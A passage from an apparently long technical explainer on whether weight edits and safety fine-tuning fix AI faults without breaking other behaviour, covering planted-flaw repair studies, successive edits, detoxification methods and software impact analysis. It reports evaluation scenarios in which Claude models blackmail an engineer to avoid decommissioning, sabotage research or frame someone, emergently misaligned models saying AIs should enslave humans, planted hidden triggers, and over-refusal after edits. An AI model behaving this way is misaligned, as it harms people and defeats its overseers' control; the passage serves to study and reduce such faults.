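- the limit for the spinal cord is lower than the patient's anatomy permits;
- a goal names an organ that is missing from the patient's file.

The main networks had 433 weights. Nusrat and Nusrat planted one flaw in each of 18 networks by altering the training data. In 12 networks, one rule applied during training only when another rule did, so the network learned to ignore it. In three, the spinal-cord threshold was off by 3 gray, the unit of radiation dose. The last three had a hidden trigger that let through requests with a missing organ if the tumour region measured between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres.

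Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the weights as text, without tools or any way to run the network. It correctly diagnosed 16 of the 18 flaws, missing two of the triggers, and its edits removed all 16. The median edit changed three weights. Nusrat and Nusrat then ran each network on 416,809 test requests before and after its repair and compared the decisions with the protocol. They tested other kinds of repair the same way.

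| Repair | Weights changed | Correct decisions made wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5.5, 16 correct diagnoses | 1 to 53 | None in 14 networks, 2 and 18 in the other two |
| Opus 5.5, two false diagnoses | 1 and 2 | 1,181 and 2,018 |
| Script told which rule was broken, 18 networks | Those of two or three hidden units | None in 12 networks, up to 5,074 in the other six |
| Fine-tuning on the original training schedule, 18 networks | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114, median 3 |
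| Fine-tuning at a constant rate, 18 networks | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538, median 32 |

The number of weights an edit changes is a poor guide to how many decisions it breaks. Fine-tuning on the original schedule changed nearly every weight and typically broke three decisions, while one of the edits based on a false diagnosis changed a single weight and broke 1,181. All 1,181 decisions were about impossible requests that no physicist would have seen.

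A correct diagnosis did not prevent regressions either. The script had the right broken rule, and it wrote a detector for that rule into the least active parts of the network, along with a strong push toward escalating. It did not check what else the edit changed, and in a third of the networks the edit overrode correct decisions.

Both false diagnoses in the table, including one of a healthy network, came after Opus 5.5 had reached its time or output limit and the researchers demanded a final answer. Opus 5.5 judged only two of the study's five healthy networks healthy without such a demand. A developer who asks a language model to find and fix a fault should treat an answer given only after such a demand as a guess.

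Nusrat and Nusrat then ran about 20 million more requests through each of the 16 good repairs. Two repairs that had looked perfect each broke one request. The two already known to be imperfect, both for the spinal-cord threshold, wrongly escalated 3 and 38 requests per million, which takes up some of a physicist's time but endangers nobody.

The correctly diagnosed repairs failed seriously only when the networks ran in 16-bit arithmetic, which developers often use for speed. Some edits contained weights as large as 20 million, and the usual 16-bit format can't hold a number above 65,504. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed. In nearly all of these, the score became undefined, and since an undefined score isn't above zero, the network sent every request to automated planning. The share of correct decisions fell to 24.8%. For one repair with weights of about 50,000, it fell to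 78.5%.

An edited model therefore has to be tested in the number format it will use when deployed. Language models mostly run in a different 16-bit format, which can represent very large numbers but keeps only two or three significant digits. Overflow is less likely in this format, but rounding can erase a small change to a large weight, so an edit that worked during development may be partly lost.

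These exact counts are possible because the protocol gives the right decision for any request. Each request is only eight numbers within known ranges, so a computer can generate millions of them and check every decision in moments. The medicine edit has no such rule, and nobody can list all the conversations people will have. A tester can still count flips on a chosen set, but a person has to judge the answers, and the set covers a tiny part of what users will type.

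Even in the clinical study, the count depended on which requests were tested. Random requests rarely fell inside the trigger's narrow volume range, so the researchers had to add 17,281 that did, which they knew to do only because they had planted the trigger themselves. They also concede that a few lines of code could screen these requests without any network. There is usually little reason to train a model when a complete written rule exists, and the models that most need careful testing are those for tasks without such a rule.

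### Language models as editors

The clinical study followed work by Takehi and colleagues, in which GPT-6 Astra edited the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B to stop it from repeating itself. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports the wider effects of that edit. The share of the model's answers to MATH-500 problems that ran into the length limit fell from 93% to 33%. Scores rose from 13.8% to 67.1% on another mathematics test and from 21.0% to 62.3% on a test of following instructions. When Astra tried to improve Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself, it achieved no meaningful gain in mathematics.

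The edit may have broken something even though scores improved on three benchmarks. MATH-500 could have revealed at most about 40 negative flips, because the unedited model solved only about 40 of its 500 problems (7.9%). An edit to a good chat model could break far more, because that model gets far more right to begin with.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, show that Astra's edit is equivalent to a kind of activation steering. It pushes the model's internal state in a fixed direction, with a strength that depends linearly on the current state. Like a rank-one edit, it can also affect conversations in which the model isn't looping. Barry found that ordinary optimisation software could do the same job in a few minutes while changing an eighth as many weights. Both results suggest that a tester can analyse the edit with familiar tools,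 without relying on Astra's account of it, though neither makes the edit worse.

Repairs work best when a specific edit can undo the fault. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) damaged image-recognition models with faults that occur when engineers move a model between systems, such as reversed colour channels or weights stored in the wrong order. Opus 5.5 repaired 123 of 162 damaged models and left all 21 healthy ones alone. It repaired the model in 115 of 124 cases after a correct diagnosis and in none of 13 after a wrong one. None of its edits lowered a model's score by more than 0.03 points.

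The same language model had done worse on healthy networks in the clinical study, where its false diagnoses did real damage. It probably did better in the image study because it could run the network up to 50 times and test an edit before submitting it. The tasks also differed in other ways, so this isn't a clean comparison. A script written afterwards, with knowledge of the fault types, did almost as well as Opus 5.5 on two of the tasks, where the script repaired 30 of 48 models and Opus 5.5 repaired 33. But on five unfamiliar types of fault, the script repaired only 4 of 15 models, while Opus 5.5 repaired all 15.

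Weight edits are much less reliable when the right answer depends on data that the editor can't see. In *Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming*, Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra small networks to repair or edit. It passed all 74 problems in which the weights alone determined the answer. On problems that tested the network's behaviour on unseen real data, such as photographs of pets, it passed 25 of 79 repairs and 23 of 43 edits. In the failures they analysed, Astra had relied on false assumptions it hadn't checked, such as how large a repair should be. The newer Astra 6.2 did far better on a sample of the hardest problems, so these pass rates will soon be out of date. A safety edit belongs in the second group of problems because its success depends on how the model behaves in future conversations.

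Language models remain the hardest networks to repair. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) gave five AI models 42 tasks of reading, writing and fixing weights, each scored from 0 to 1. Opus 5.5 averaged 0.83 at writing small networks from scratch but 0.40 at fixing faults, and the five models mostly failed to correct a language model's behaviour without harming its general abilities. They also did no better than guessing at distinguishing difficult edits from those that were impossible because the model being edited had never learned the skill. The scores are lower bounds because the benchmark gives zero to any run flagged for possible cheating until somebody reviews it, and nobody had yet reviewed the flagged runs.

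The benchmark's penalty for side effects would be too mild for a safety edit. A 10% drop in general ability lowers the score by only a fifth, and negative flips don't lower it if the edit fixes as many other answers.

A repair can also restore a model's behaviour without restoring its original weights. *Can an LLM Repair a Language Model in Weight Space Without Gradient Training?* (Bolla, Upadhayula and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, in which adding (3, 0) to a column of weights (1, 2) damages it to (4, 2). A repair that removes everything in the direction of the damage produces (0, 2) instead of the original (1, 2), because it also removes the part of the original that pointed the same way. In the paper's experiments on five small language models, repairs of this kind raised average accuracy on a narrow completion task from 24.9% to 71.3%, whether a language model or a script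 chose the settings. Accuracy on that task doesn't show what else the model used the removed part for.

Diagnosis is another obstacle for the medicine edit. Takehi and colleagues gave Astra two copies of a language model, one of them trained to be sycophantic. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* reports that Astra couldn't tell which copy was sycophantic from the weights alone. It could tell once it was allowed to inspect the attention patterns, which record how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it reads. Maier cautions that some experiments in that work cover thousands of trials and others only three or four correct answers.

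### Successive edits

A model in service will need more than one correction, and each new edit can undo an old one. After several rank-one edits to the same matrix, the output for an input x is

Wx + u₁(v₁·x) + u₂(v₂·x) + u₃(v₃·x) + …

The first edit sets u₁ so that the first two terms sum to the right answer for its target. Every later term that overlaps with this target changes the answer again.

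In the toy medicine case, the first edit made the model send ex-smokers to a doctor. Suppose the developer corrects this with a second edit that uses u₂ = (3, −3) and v₂ = (1, 0, 0), which points at the input for giving something up. The ex-smoker gets praise again, but the second edit also brings back the original fault. The user who stopped their prescribed medicine gets praise too, because their scores return to the original 2 and 1.

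The developer could instead require that the second edit not affect the first target, meaning v₂·x = 0 for x = (1, 1, 0). Subtracting v₂'s component along x changes v₂ to (½, −½, 0).

| The user says they… | Praise and doctor scores after the first edit | After a plain second edit | After a constrained second edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| stopped their prescribed medicine | −1 and 4 | 2 and 1 | −1 and 4 |
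| gave up smoking | 0.5 and 1.5 | 3.5 and −1.5 | 2 and 0 |
| take a prescribed medicine | −1.5 and 2.5 | −1.5 and 2.5 | −3 and 4 |

Both fixes now hold, but the scores for the user who only takes a medicine move further from the original 0 and 1. Although the same response still wins here, a third edit would start from a more distorted model.

AlphaEdit, a method introduced in 2024, applies this idea to ordinary knowledge as well as to earlier edits. It builds on MEMIT and works in four steps:

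1. Run a large sample of ordinary text through the model and record the inputs (keys) that reach the matrix to be edited. Call this collection K₀.
2. Find the directions that these keys hardly ever use. Together they approximate the null space of K₀, the set of directions orthogonal to every key in it.
3. Build a matrix P that keeps the part of any input lying in those directions and removes the rest. For ordinary keys, PK₀ is close to zero.
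4. Look for an edit of the form ΔP that produces the new answers, with a penalty for changing the outputs on keys from earlier edits.

The edited matrix is W + ΔP, and its output on the ordinary keys is WK₀ + ΔPK₀, which is almost the same as WK₀. AlphaEdit therefore prevents the edit from affecting most old knowledge, whereas MEMIT balances preserving that knowledge against storing the new facts.

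The protection covers only inputs that resemble the sample, and it can also be too strong. If the sample contains people who gave something up and people who take medicine, P removes both directions. The input for stopping medicine is their sum, so P removes that too, and the medicine edit has no effect on it. Real matrices have thousands of directions, and AlphaEdit does not protect those that ordinary text uses only faintly, so in practice an edit usually has some directions left to use. But an edit that must separate two closely related behaviours needs exactly the directions that both use.

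Without such constraints, the weights can grow very large. In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) tracked the norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) of an edited matrix in Llama-2 7B. Under MEMIT, the norm rose only from 117 to 122 over the first 100 successive edits, but it reached 6,307 after 500 edits and 9,291 after 1,000, by which point the largest single weight had grown from 0.7 to 200. ROME more than doubled the norm within 100 edits. The norm is quick to compute, so a developer can check it after every edit, but the MEMIT results show that a low norm after 100 edits is little evidence that it will still be low after 500.

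Li and Chu attribute the decline to edits that resemble one another and to superfluous entries that interfere. At least 80% of the entries in a MEMIT edit were unnecessary for its purpose. Their method, AdaEdit, computes edits that overlap less and trims each one before adding it. AdaEdit reduced the decline, as RECT's trimming had, but simply deleting the smallest entries helped only slightly.

Another answer is to keep the corrections out of the weights. Kim, in *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write as Code*, describes a small model with a separate layer for new facts. After 10,000 successive edits, it answered 99.9% of the edited questions and 97.4% of their paraphrases, and 98.2% of its unrelated answers stayed the same. Fine-tuning and LoRA recalled at most 36.3% of the edits and ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A lookup layer suits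 facts because they have a recognisable subject. Sycophancy has no such subject, so a layer that had to recognise every conversation about stopping medicine would have the same coverage problem as GRACE.

A developer can also avoid stacking edits by returning to the unedited model each time and computing one joint edit for all the faults found so far. MEMIT's 10,000 edits to GPT-J were made in a single batch and barely lowered accuracy on unrelated facts. When Li, Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits in sequence, the models stopped producing sensible text. The contrast isn't exact, because they used other models, and Gu, Xu and colleagues found that large batches do harm as well. A joint edit does take every target into account at once, but it also changes the model in new ways, so it needs the full set of tests again.

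The chance of having introduced a hidden regression grows as edits accumulate. Suppose each edit that passes its tests has a 3.4% chance of carrying one. After ten such edits, if the risks are independent, the chance of at least one hidden regression is 1 − 0.966¹⁰, or about 29%.

The regressions are probably not independent, because the edits change the same matrices and so interfere with one another. The developer also probably uses the same tests each time, and a gap that lets one regression through will let similar ones through later. In that case, the chance of at least one regression would be lower than 29%, but a model with one would be more likely to have several.

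If each edit's own risk stays at 3.4%, the chance of at least one regression in ten edits can't exceed 34%, the sum of the risks, even if the risks are dependent. The greater danger is that the risk grows from edit to edit, as the evidence on successive edits suggests it will. If it climbed steadily from 3.4% for the first edit to 6.8% for the tenth, independent risks would give about a 41% chance of at least one regression. The developer should therefore not assume that a method that was safe for the first edit is still safe for the tenth, and should rerun the target tests of every earlier edit after each new one.

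## What safety edits fix and what they disturb

Tests for harmful behaviour have no fixed set of correct answers, so researchers usually collect prompts that provoke the behaviour and have a judge, often another AI model, decide whether each answer is acceptable. An edit can score well on such a test and still leave most of the fault in place. It can also score well by ruining the model's answers, because a judge that checks only for harm will accept nonsense.

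### Fixes that fit the test too closely

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving when they act on their own. Three tests placed the model in a fictional organisation and gave it a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model learned that the man about to decommission it was having an affair, and it could blackmail him. In another it could sabotage research, and in the third it could frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across the three tests.

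The researchers first generated scenarios much like the tests and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing wrong. The failure rate fell only to 15%. They then produced new transcripts using extra instructions that led the assistant to discuss its ethical reasons, and removed those instructions before training. This lowered the rate to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. If the training caused no new failures, the three versions fixed roughly 32%, 86% and 95% of the failures on these tests.

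But training on imitations of the tests did not reduce misalignment on a separate automated audit that covers a broader range of misconduct. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because they make the fault harder to detect without removing much of it.

A dataset in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas worked better, though it looked much less like the tests. Trained on 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of this material, Sonnet 4 did as well on the tests as it did with 85 million tokens of imitation scenarios, and it had the best overall score on the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, barely below where it started. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution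 and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

Anthropic used the imitation scenarios for two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

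In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) is more pessimistic about Anthropic's experience, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The success of the advice data is compatible with this, because Kutasov and colleagues found that data after trying many variants. Lindsey also warns that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so a tester who reads only what a model writes may miss more faults than before.

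How well the medicine edit works depends largely on whether the fault is narrow. Kutasov and colleagues think it sensible to train directly against a narrow problem, such as a particular trick for getting past a model's safeguards. But if the model praises people for stopping their tablets because it tends to praise everyone, training on a thousand conversations about tablets will probably correct its replies about tablets without fixing the broader tendency. The developer can check this with held-out tests, which play no part in making or tuning the edit. These tests have to differ in kind from the training conversations. A user who plans to skip a cancer screening would be a useful test, while another rewording of "I've stopped my tablets" would add little.

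### One example, one matrix

*Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced SafeEdit, a benchmark for edits meant to prevent harmful answers. It combines 540 harmful questions with 48 attack prompts, which are designed to stop a model from refusing, for example by promising it a tip. After editing a model on one question and one attack, the tester tries the same pair again, the question without any attack, the question with a new attack, a new question with the old attack, and a new question with a new attack. These tests give a much better estimate of the edit's coverage than testing with a paraphrase does.

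Their editing method, DINM, needs only one harmful request, with a safe and an unsafe response to it. It works in four steps:

1. Run both responses through the model and find the layer where its internal states differ most.
2. Select one matrix in that layer, of the same kind that ROME rewrites, and freeze all the other weights.
3. Adjust the matrix over a few training steps to make the safe response more probable, with a penalty for changing the model's answer to an ordinary question.
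4. Add a sentence to the end of every user's message, telling the model to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

The third step minimises

c × [−log P(safe response | attack)] + KL,

where KL measures how far the edited model's word probabilities on the ordinary question have moved from the unedited model's, and c sets the balance between the two aims. The fourth step is an ordinary prompt and changes no weights. Wang and colleagues also tested the sentence and the weight edit separately, which makes it possible to see what each contributes.

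| Model and version | Safe responses, average of five tests | Trivia questions right | Summary score | Fluency score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B Chat, unedited | 43.7% | 55.2% | 22.3 | 6.7 |
| With the added sentence only | 64.8% | 52.3% | 21.0 | 6.6 |
| With the weight edit only | 81.7% | 54.3% | 21.9 | 5.9 |
| With both | 88.6% | 53.4% | 20.2 | 5.3 |
| Mistral 7B, unedited | 46.1% | 51.2% | 16.4 | 5.3 |
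| With the added sentence only | 71.6% | 40.8% | 13.3 | 5.9 |
| With the weight edit only | 80.3% | 50.6% | 17.6 | 4.7 |
| With both | 96.6% | 47.5% | 13.0 | 4.6 |

The added sentence alone produced about half of the full safety gain. It also seems to have caused most of the damage to ordinary tasks. Mistral's trivia score fell by 10 points with the sentence alone and by less than one point with the weight edit alone. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower trivia score to overfitting, meaning that the edited model imitates the refusal in its training example. When asked which city is home to the International Criminal Court, for instance, it apologises and says it has no opinions. Such refusals do occur, but the separate tests suggest that the sentence accounts for more of the lost points. The weight edit lowered the fluency score, which drops when a model repeats itself.

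That repetition is a serious problem. Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*, retested DINM on six models with 7 or 8 billion weights. In a test with 50 attacks, it eliminated most unsafe answers, but the edited versions of Llama-3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral 7B produced almost nothing but loops such as "Car. Car. Car. Car." Automatic safety classifiers usually label such text safe. Only Qwen2 7B gave safe answers without noticeable repetition. Gentler edits caused less repetition but left more unsafe answers. Dong and colleagues may have edited more forcefully than Wang and colleagues, so it is unclear how many of the original successes were such loops.

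Dong and colleagues then counted unsafe and repetitive answers together as failures and chose the settings that kept the total low. With these settings they edited each model ten times in a row, once for each of ten attacks, and retested all ten attacks after every edit. The number of failures kept falling, as it should have, only for Llama-2 7B. Three models began to repeat themselves badly. In Ministral 8B the edits interfered with one another and unsafe answers increased. Qwen2 7B improved at first but got worse after the eighth edit.

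Edits made in English mostly failed to protect against the same attacks in eight other languages, including Spanish, French and Hindi. Qwen2 7B edited with DINM was again the main exception. The developer of the medicine edit therefore can't assume that a fix made in English will work in Portuguese, and should run the target tests in every language the product supports.

### A learned prefix with the weights frozen

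Arif and colleagues need answers from a safer model to train their prefix, which leaves the faulty model's weights unchanged. They first train the prefix to make the faulty model imitate those answers, then to make the model prefer them to its own. The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred answer more likely relative to a rejected one. The prefix for Llama-2 7B contains about 200,000 numbers, compared with 40 million in the LoRA adapter they also tested. The adapter reduced toxicity by 73% and the prefix by 69%.

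The table gives the toxic rate (how often deliberately provocative prompts drew toxic text) and the score on MMLU (a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects).

| Model | Toxic rate before | Toxic rate after | MMLU before | MMLU after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2 7B | 92.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% | 45.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 85.8% | 23.3% | 66.0% | 65.9% |
| Aya-23 8B | 88.3% | 1.7% | 49.4% | 44.0% |

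The two Llama models kept nearly all their general knowledge, but Aya-23 lost some in reaching its very low toxic rate. In a breakdown by subject, its score fell from 66% to 52% in computer security and from 77% to 66% in world religions. (The MMLU totals are approximate. The breakdown gives Llama-3 a starting score of 58.6% instead of 66.0%.) So freezing the weights does not by itself protect a model's other abilities.

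A model's writing can also change without much effect on its multiple-choice scores. Llama-3's MMLU score hardly moved, but the perplexity of its text, a measure of how hard the text is for a language model to predict, rose from 8.2 to 13.9. This might mean clumsier prose or just unfamiliar wording, and someone would have to read the answers to tell which.

Prefixes interfere with one another much as weight edits do. In a test on Llama-2 7B, a prefix trained to reduce toxicity lowered the toxic rate from 100% to 43%. When Arif and colleagues trained the same prefix further to reduce gender bias, the toxic rate rose to 58%, even though half of the new training examples were about toxicity. When they instead trained a second prefix for bias and used both, the rate was 83%. Averaging two separately trained prefixes returned it to 100%.

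### Refusals and lost abilities

The most common complaint about safety edits is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. *Adaptive Detoxification* (2025) treats this as a general fault of existing edits and calls it over-editing. It adds ordinary instructions to SafeEdit's tests because, of all harmless inputs, these are the most similar to the ones being edited. It also introduces ToxEdit, a method that checks the model's internal state for signs of toxicity as the model runs. This detector works partly like an "if" statement in code, so the edit can only be as precise as the detector.

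Over-refusal is easy to overlook because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a test of only harmful requests. General benchmarks reveal it only indirectly. If a model's trivia score falls, the model may have lost the information, or it may be refusing questions it could still answer. A tester should count refusals separately from wrong answers because the remedies differ.

In *FlipGuard*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to count regressions after this sort of training. They took models already trained to follow instructions and trained them further on human preferences, using either DPO or PPO, an older method that rewards the model for answers a scoring program rates highly. A judge then compared each new answer with the earlier model's answer to the same prompt. Depending on the data, the method and the judge, the new answer was worse in 19% to 56%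 of cases. On a Chinese dataset about responsibility and safety, one judge rated 53% of answers worse after DPO and 27% better.

Zhu and colleagues call these rates negative flip rates, but they are not comparable with the rate used here. Their denominator is all the comparisons, not just the answers that were good before, and an answer counted as a loss may be only slightly worse and still acceptable. The judges also disagreed widely, with three of them putting one DPO model's losses at 24%, 40% and 56%. There is also no baseline for chance. If a judge compared two answers from the same unchanged model and never declared a tie, each side would lose about half the time.

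The proposed remedy, FlipGuard, adds a penalty during training only on examples where the new model does worse than the old one. For the DPO model on the Chinese data, it reduced the losses from 53% to 31%, according to the same judge.

In the FlipGuard paper's benchmarks, the average score on six academic tests fell only from 60.5% to 58.6% after DPO, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.9% to 5.5%. With FlipGuard, the GSM8K score was still only 24.7%.

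Such before-and-after scores give a lower limit on the negative flip rate. If a score falls from a to b, then at least a − b of the items went from right to wrong, so

negative flip rate ≥ (a − b) ÷ a.

The table applies this to several results. For one of them, a second comparison, Wang and colleagues averaged three runs of DINM and also gave Mistral 7B two kinds of conventional safety training.

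| Change | Ordinary test | Before | After | Negative flip rate, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety prefix, Llama-3 8B | MMLU | 66.0% | 65.9% | Under 1% |
| Safety prefix, Llama-2 7B | MMLU | 45.7% | 45.1% | 1% |
| DINM, Llama-2 7B Chat | Trivia | 55.2% | 51.6% | 6% |
| Safety prefix, Aya-23 8B | MMLU | 49.4% | 44.0% | 11% |
| DINM, Mistral 7B | Trivia | 51.2% | 42.9% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning on safe answers, Mistral 7B | Trivia | 51.2% | 10.3% | 80% |
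| DPO for general preferences, Mistral 7B | School mathematics | 39.9% | 5.5% | 86% |
| DPO for safety, Mistral 7B | Trivia | 51.2% | 6.1% | 88% |

The same method can be nearly harmless to one model and damaging to another, as earlier experiments with edits to code knowledge also found. Conventional fine-tuning on safe answers did by far the most damage here, but only to Mistral 7B. It lowered Llama-2 7B Chat's trivia score by less than one point, probably because that model had already been trained extensively as a chat assistant. Mistral 7B had not, so the safety examples were a much bigger change for it.

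### Small changes with broad effects

A safety edit can be too narrow or spill over into nearby requests, and it can also change behavior unrelated to the training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests that the assistant answered with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code.

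Whether the model became malicious depended on the context of the training examples. When the user in those examples asked for insecure code to use in a security class, the model learned to write the same kind of code without becoming malicious.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips about sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. A single rank-one adapter, which has the same form as the edit W + uvᵀ, was enough to produce it. Such an edit is about as small as a weight edit can be, so a low rank does not guarantee a narrow effect.

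OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers an explanation. A language model learns from its training text to imitate many kinds of character. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters, which became stronger in the misaligned models. On this account, a model trained on covertly harmful answers learns to play a bad character in general more easily than it learns one isolated bad habit. Further training on a few hundred good examples restored normal behaviour.

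All this training data was harmful, so these experiments don't show that a safety edit will make a model malicious. Betley and colleagues saw no such effect after fine-tuning on secure code. The closest match with harmless data is Anthropic's advice dataset. A small amount of narrow training on it also changed the model's conduct in very different situations, but for the better. In both cases, the reasons the examples implied mattered more than the actions they showed.

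This could matter for the medicine edit. If the developer trains the model on hundreds of replies that say only "See your doctor," the model might learn to be curt, or to avoid every question about health. Replies that explain why stopping a medicine suddenly can be dangerous, and that treat the user as an adult, seem less likely to have this effect. Nobody has tested this case, so the developer should also check the tone of answers on unrelated subjects.

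### Why nobody can state a bad-fix rate

The software range of 5% to 24% is the share of fixes that break something, while most of the figures for safety edits are shares of answers. For example, one fix made Aya-23 miss at least 11% of the MMLU questions it used to get right, which measures how much that fix broke. To get a rate comparable to the software range, somebody would have to collect many safety edits, decide what counts as a bad one, and calculate the share that are bad.

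The two closest studies have opposite results. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked alone on ten kinds of misconduct, one at a time. It searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained models. In all ten cases, it found a fix that improved the target benchmarks "without degrading capabilities". In Dong and colleagues' test of successive edits, only one of six models kept improving.

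Neither result gives a general rate. If 26% of fixes were bad, ten successes in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Claude was also searching for a fix that worked, so its discarded attempts weren't counted as failures. Steady scores on capability benchmarks can also hide negative flips, where the edited model gets wrong what the original got right. Dong and colleagues tested a method that edits from a single example, and they stacked ten such edits on small models, though a developer would probably have stopped long before the tenth.

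Few studies of safety edits report which individual answers went from right to wrong, or how often the unedited model gives different answers when run twice. There is no agreed threshold for how many lost answers make an edit bad. Most importantly, there is no public record of the edits that companies release and the faults that users later find in them. Some failed updates have made the news, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many updates went well.

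For planning a first edit with a method that nobody has tried on the model, 50% seems a more prudent starting estimate of the regression risk than the 15% borrowed from software. If the tests catch 80% of regressions, an edit that passes them has a 17% chance of carrying one under the 50% estimate, compared with 3.4% under the 15% estimate. An AI developer who kept records like those of Firefox's developers could replace the 50% guess with a measured rate after a few dozen edits.

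## Predicting what an edit will change before testing it

Developers can't test every conversation, so they need some idea of where an edit is likely to do damage. Programmers have the same problem after changing code, and they use change-impact analysis to address it. Arnold and Bohner defined this in *Impact Analysis* (1993) as finding out what to modify to make a change, or what consequences the change may have. They judged an analysis by comparing the estimated impact set, all the parts of the program that the analysis flags, with the actual impact set, the parts that programmers end up modifying.

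### Following calls and data through a program

Suppose a pharmacy's program has five functions:

- `read_date` turns text such as "3 May" into a date.
- `days_left` calls `read_date`, works out how many days of medicine a patient has left, and saves the number in the patient's record.
- `remind` calls `days_left` and sends the patient a message if the number is low.
- `weekly_report` reads the saved numbers and lists the patients who are running out.
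- `print_label` calls `read_date` and prints an expiry date on a box.

A programmer changes the way `days_left` rounds part-days. The analysis then takes five steps:

1. List the changed parts. Here that is only `days_left`.
2. Follow the calls back. `remind` calls `days_left`, so patients may get their messages on a different day.
3. Follow the data. `weekly_report` never calls `days_left`, but it reads the number that `days_left` saved, so the report may change too.
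4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each newly affected function. Nothing calls `remind` or `weekly_report` or reads data from them, so the search ends.
5. Pick out the tests that run any affected function.

The analysis flags three functions, and the programmer can skip tests that run only `read_date` and `print_label`. A change to `read_date`, however, could affect `days_left` and `print_label` directly, and `remind` and `weekly_report` through `days_left`, so the programmer would have to rerun all the tests.

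Changing a function can also affect the functions it calls, if it starts passing them different inputs. Ufuktepe, Tuglular and Palaniappan (2022), in *Tracking Code Bug Fix Ripple Effects Based on Change Patterns*, used a tool that estimates the probability of such effects. For 232 bug fixes in eight Java projects, it predicted that a fix would affect between 0.4% and 5% of a project's functions, depending on the project. Nobody checked these predictions against the fixes' real effects, but they show how local programmers can expect a code fix to be.

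*Chianti* (Ren, Shah and colleagues, 2003) presents a tool for Java that uses static analysis, which works from the code alone. The tool compares two versions of a program and breaks the differences into small changes, such as adding or altering a method (Java's name for a function). It then works out which methods each test could call. A test counts as affected if it could call a method that the programmer changed or deleted, or if one of its calls now leads to a different method. The tool also lists which small changes could have affected each test, so a programmer whose test fails knows where to look.

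Ren and colleagues tried Chianti on six months of changes to the program Daikon. On average, the changes between one version and the next affected 62.4% of the tests, but each affected test depended on fewer than 6% of those changes. In a study of a full year of Daikon's history, Ren, Shah and colleagues (2004) found that the share of affected tests was 52%. Each comparison covered many changes at once, so a single fix would presumably affect fewer tests.

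Dynamic analysis instead records which functions run, and in what order, while people or tests use the program. It doesn't flag calls that could happen but never do. However, it will miss the weekly report if nobody opens it during the recording.

### How accurate the predictions are

*A survey of code-based change impact analysis techniques* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2012) explains two measures of an impact analysis's accuracy: precision, the share of flagged parts that the change affects, and recall, the share of affected parts that the analysis flags. An analysis that flags the whole program has perfect recall but is useless because it doesn't narrow down what to test.

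*A large-scale study of call graph-based impact prediction using mutation testing* (2017) planted 17,000 small errors in ten Java projects and compared how each error spread with predictions from four kinds of call graph, a map of which functions call which. The more sophisticated graphs caught more of the effects, but the simplest one balanced precision and recall best.

Even developers who know a program can greatly underestimate how much of it they will have to change. In *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, Lindvall and Sandahl (1998) followed a project at the telecoms company Ericsson for four years and compared the developers' predictions with the changes they later made. According to Jönsson and Lindvall's textbook chapter *Impact Analysis*, the program had 136 classes (units of code that group related functions and data). The developers predicted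 they would have to change 30 classes but changed 94. All 30 predictions were right, so precision was 100%, but recall was only 32%. For single requirements, the developers changed up to seven times as many classes as predicted.

The Ericsson developers were predicting how much code they would have to rewrite for new features, not what a fix would break. But a developer listing the behaviours an edit might disturb could easily make the same mistake, and write a list that is sensible but far too short. Lindvall and Sandahl also found that the developers didn't know how accurate their predictions were. Experience may not help much either. When Jørgensen and Sjøberg studied 54 software maintainers at a Norwegian company, the most experienced were no better than the others at predicting problems.

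### Why a neural network has no useful call graph

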